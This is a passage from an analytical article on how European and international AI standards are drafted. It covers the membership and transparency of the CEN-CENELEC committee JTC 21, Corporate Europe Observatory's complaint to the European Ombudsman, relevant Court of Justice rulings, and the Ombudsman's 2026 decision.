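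However, ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so on the JRC's reasoning it can't give a presumption of conformity. An impact assessment also doesn't determine what the vendor must do about any harm identified. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the vendor considers the results in its risk assessment, then applies criteria it has set itself.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but mainly from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that buys hiring software is usually exempt. The vendor's risk management, and therefore the wording of prEN 18228, thus matters more for job applicants than for people who apply for a state benefit.

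In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) issued a joint Seoul Statement on AI standards. They want standards to cover social as well as technical questions, and they want to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other. ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, said the organisations "must systematically include social and human rights considerations into our standards work", as quoted in ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices*.

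This is a clear commitment from organisations that have mostly left rights to lawyers, but understanding how standards affect rights is a more modest goal than changing a definition or adding a requirement. ISO and IEC could do either when they next revise 42001. They could require an organisation to rate harm to the people its system affects separately from harm to itself, and forbid it to offset one against the other. The hiring vendor would then have to record the harm to the 2,000 women in its risk register even if none of them ever sued.

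## Whether the drafting of AI standards meets the principles it writes down

The people who write requirements like these help decide how much protection a job applicant gets. In Europe they sit on JTC 21, and outsiders can't look up which companies its experts work for or read its minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 (case 2025/1974/MIK). In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration but encouraged the European Commission to push for more openness.

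The complaint was against the Commission because the Ombudsman investigates only EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The OECD and ISO/IEC principles don't strictly apply to a standards committee either, since they concern AI systems and the organisations behind them. But JTC 21 is working out how transparent AI companies must be with the people their systems affect, and those people can reasonably expect some transparency from the committee too.

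### What the complaint asked for

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups. The European Commission, in its reply to the Ombudsman, lists four demands:

- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards.
- Consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The public should be able to read the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups.
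- The Commission should do more to balance the interests represented.

In May 2025 the group had also made an ordinary request for documents showing the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. The Commission answered in August that the department responsible didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. The group did not ask the Commission to reconsider.

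That answer depends on what counts as holding a document, because EU law on public access covers only documents that an institution holds. JTC 21 keeps its minutes on an online platform, and five officials from the EU's AI Office have access to the committee's folders there. These officials may therefore be able to read minutes that the public cannot obtain from them.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 apparent members of JTC 21 through LinkedIn and other online sources.

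| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on it.

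The European Commission has given two different accounts of the membership. In its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, it acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of the more than 200 experts. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire launched in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

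Both sides could be describing much the same committee. Only 54 of the 143 people in the complainant's sample worked directly for corporations, so the sample is 62% non-corporate if self-employed consultants count as independent. The sample is also incomplete. If the committee had exactly 200 members and none of the 57 missing ones worked for a corporation or consultancy, the committee's corporate and consultancy share would be 39%, not 55%. If all of them did, it would be 68%. A list of affiliations would settle the matter, but the questionnaire results are on the platform, which the public can't access.

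Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert recalled seeing people from seven countries make nearly the same argument and later realising that they had the same line manager. Working groups decide by consensus, and members at meetings hear only a speaker's name and country, so seven similar opinions from seven countries look like broad agreement. Both accounts are anonymous, so nobody can check how common this is. If speakers had to name their employer or client, the other experts could judge for themselves.

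Industry doesn't hold every important position. Small Business Standards leads Working Group 2, the trade union confederation ETUC has led a task group on inclusiveness since 2023, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. These three and the environmental coalition ECOS each receive an average of between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year from the EU to take part in European standardisation. The money has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery, and none of the four has a vote.

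### How a draft becomes a standard

A European standard starts in a working group, where experts speak for themselves or their employers. CEN and CENELEC then open the draft to a *public enquiry*, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote. The result depends on both the number of countries in favour and their populations. If the standard passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify it. The Commission then decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

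SC 42 follows the ordinary ISO/IEC procedure. Experts write a working draft, the committee's national members comment on it, and the draft then goes to a twelve-week ballot. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A final ballot on the finished text may follow.

| Stage | Who takes part in JTC 21 | Who takes part in SC 42 |
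|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Experts from national bodies; the four funded organisations; Commission officials as observers | Experts from national bodies and approved partner organisations |
| Comment | Anyone, through a national body | National bodies, many of which invite public comments |
| Vote | National bodies | National bodies |
| Check by public authorities | Commission before citation; European Parliament and governments can object afterwards | None |

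In each national body, a "mirror committee" of members, who usually pay a fee, decides how the body will vote. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees, but a small German company can normally join only the German one. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry makes up more than half of the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

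Suppose a charity for people who stammer wants the risk management standard to require separate tests for small groups. If it can pay the fee and spare the time, it can join a national body and try to get an expert into the working group. Otherwise it must wait for the public enquiry, when the structure of the draft is already difficult to change. It can comment then, but without the minutes it can't see who opposed its proposal or why. One expert from a nonprofit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

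The charity would find it even harder to influence SC 42. The four organisations with EU funding have no automatic right to join it, and taking part in both committees takes twice as much time and money. Yet many European drafts have started from ISO/IEC texts. A plan that JTC 21's chair published in 2024 showed that more than a third of the standards the committee was developing were very similar to ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could find an editor for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of those had an editor from a company. An editor can't impose a text, but everyone else has to argue for changes to the editor's draft.

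### Two judgments about who is responsible for standards

The complaint relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In the first case, James Elliott Construction sued the supplier of crushed stone that had swollen and cracked a youth centre the company built in Dublin. The contract referred to a standard for such stone that was based on a European harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text that a private organisation had written.

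In *James Elliott* (2016) the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards, because those cited in the Official Journal form part of EU law. It based this partly on the Commission's role in requesting the standard, subjecting the work to "detailed monitoring" and deciding whether to cite the result.

In the second case, two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused because CEN owns the copyright and the national bodies sell the standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards were part of the law, which people have a right to know.

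The complainant concluded that the drafting should be open as well. The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished version, and that the 2024 judgment therefore can't require it to release drafts or minutes. It added that it had to refuse because releasing them would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, took neither side on this point. In her April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission is right that the judgment doesn't cover these documents, but there may be other public interests in releasing them. People read a finished law to obey it or rely on it, but they read a draft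 so that they can change it, and it is too late for that once the Commission cites the standard.

The 2024 judgment does affect whether people have to pay to read a standard. When the Commission wrote to the Ombudsman, it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. By the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law when the Commission cited it in October 2026, so the Commission has to release a copy to anyone who asks. EN ISO/IEC 42001 isn't harmonised, so the judgment doesn't help a rejected job applicant who wants to read it to find out what the employer's certificate means. She normally has to buy the standard.

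### What the Commission accepts and refuses

In January 2025 the Commission, referring to CEN and CENELEC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content they produce" or for how they produce it. European Ombudsman Anjinho opened her inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, in which she found this position difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The Commission then clarified its position and accepted that it must monitor the drafting process in detail and check each final draft.

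The European Commission said it monitors the drafting through seven officials registered with JTC 21 as observers without a vote, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the AI Act is implemented. They attend plenary and working group meetings, explain the law and warn the experts about problems that would later prevent citation. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months, including on how they have helped small businesses and civil society to participate.

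In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. They found problems with the standards' scope, structure and amount of technical detail, and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission will use its own staff for the final reviews instead of outside consultants. The reviewers will check, for example, that others can repeat a standard's tests and that its requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices. If a standard falls short, the Commission can refuse to cite it and consider writing "common specifications" of its own.

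But the Commission also describes standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It says it may check that the committee follows the rules and that a standard matches the law, but may not interfere with technical content. This distinction is fairly clear when a standard sets the thickness of a cable, but much less clear when it sets how many wrongful rejections make a risk unacceptable, because that technical figure is also a decision about people's rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act in effect delegates political decisions to the standards bodies.

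In practice the officials have been more active than this description suggests. In *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 study comparing the EU's influence over several standards organisations, Hennessy and Mügge point out that by the EU's own admission it has intervened in AI standards in exceptional ways, especially on fundamental rights. They also warn that using this influence could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. Companies may trust a committee's consensus less if officials steered it, but the public would then have even more reason to want the minutes, which would show what the Commission asked for.

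The Commission also rejected the rules for its expert groups as a model. Those experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission objected that this would exclude people who work for AI providers and deprive JTC 21 of expertise it needs. But only people who serve in a personal capacity must make this declaration, and others can openly represent a company or an interest. The expert group behind the EU's Ethics Guidelines included people from Google and IBM, and the Commission published their names. JTC 21 could adopt the duty to disclose without excluding anybody.

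### Reasons for confidentiality

Experts may negotiate more frankly in private. For example, someone from a company that sells hiring software might admit in a meeting that the industry could easily test its products on people who stammer, but might not say so if her employer's competitors or lawyers could read it the next day. The CEN-CENELEC code of conduct protects this frankness. Participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes must not reveal who else took part, or their affiliations, without consent.

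This is a good reason not to publish recordings or a list of who said what. It doesn't justify withholding the membership list, which reveals nobody's arguments. Minutes could also record decisions and the reasons for them without naming the speakers. Corporate Europe Observatory's report quotes the code without the clause about unofficial information, which makes the rule look stricter than it is. But some members seem to read it just as strictly. One told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad that they couldn't even discuss who was on the committee.

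The Commission gave data protection as a reason in 2025. Many experts are volunteers whose employers or charities pay their travel, and a list of names could expose them to lobbying or abuse. But the complainant asked mainly for affiliations, and CEN and CENELEC could publish how many experts each organisation has without naming them, although an organisation's only expert might still be easy to identify. Some national bodies already publish who takes part in their AI committees, and many members of JTC 21 advertise their role on LinkedIn. But the platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so somebody would first have to collect the affiliations.

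The financial argument against disclosure is stronger for drafts than for minutes or lists of participants. National bodies sell standards, and the income helps to pay for the system that writes them. If anyone could download a nearly final draft free of charge, some companies would use it instead of buying the standard. Few companies, if any, would use old minutes or a list of participants that way. The Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman that it would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's "business model" before requiring disclosure of who is in the groups or what they produce. This is sensible for drafts, but it is hard to see why a list of participants' employers would need such an assessment.

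Publishing working drafts could also slow the committee down, because someone would have to read what might be hundreds of comments on passages that the experts were about to delete. But publishing an agenda takes only a few minutes. Secrecy has not prevented delays. The dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 took place behind closed doors and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, delayed the start of work on the quality management standard by more than a year.

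JTC 21 has been more open than most standards committees. It has a public website, and its task group helps to produce a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) tells readers that all current projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details. ISO/IEC's definition of transparency covers only "appropriate" activities and decisions, and JTC 21 largely decides for itself what is appropriate, so it could still claim to be transparent in that sense.

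### How the deadline set speed against inclusion

By October 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed two deadlines for the AI Act standards, and the Commission had urged them to act. That month they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of experts who were already active would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them. A draft with enough support in the public enquiry could also be published without a separate formal vote.

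The small drafting group saves time because five people can agree on a sentence faster than fifty. It also favours those who can spare the most hours, and few people in civil society can. The working groups could still comment, but they have less influence commenting on a finished text than helping to write it.

Dropping the formal vote removes a safeguard. Under the ordinary procedure, the charity for people who stammer can comment during the enquiry, check whether the working group has accepted its comment in the revised draft, and ask its national body to vote against the standard if it hasn't. Without the formal vote, the national body has to cast its only vote before it knows how the working group will deal with the comments.

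This shortcut may even cause delays. A national body with moderate doubts can normally support a draft at the enquiry and reject it later if nothing improves. If the enquiry could be its last chance to reject the draft, it has a reason to do so then. The shortcut may have helped cause the quality management standard to fail its enquiry, although that draft also had many critics.

Time pressure can also affect what the standards cover. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight*, reported that it forced experts to weigh covering more of the AI Act's duties against further delay. A hurried committee will probably leave out whatever is hardest to agree on, which in these standards is often fundamental rights. A provider could then follow every standard and still have little guidance on the duties that matter most to the people its system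 assesses.

The case for shortcuts is weaker now than in October 2025, because the EU has since postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months. A vendor may take a year to change its software and paperwork, so companies still need the standards well before the duties start. But there now seems to be enough time to hold a second vote, lasting a couple of months, on the drafts that are still unfinished.

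### The Ombudsman's decision

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's participation, so she concluded that there was no maladministration.

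The European Ombudsman also stressed the importance of transparency in designing any measures that will be key to implementing EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. Her announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), used "asked" instead of "encouraged", but an Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding on the Commission.

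Corporate Europe Observatory therefore lost its formal complaint but got some support for its main concern. The Ombudsman was judging whether the Commission had behaved properly under the present rules, which leave CEN and CENELEC free to keep most of their documents private. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes changing those rules so that the EU's regulation on standardisation reflects the status of harmonised standards as part of EU law.

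Without new legislation, the Commission could write a duty to disclose affiliations into its next request for standards, and CEN and CENELEC would then have to accept the duty or turn down the request. It could also ask for figures on affiliations in the six-monthly reports and publish those figures. The Commission has already used the result of the 2025 questionnaire on JTC 21's membership to defend the committee, so the easiest first step would be to ask CEN and CENELEC to publish the figures and explain who counted as "independent".
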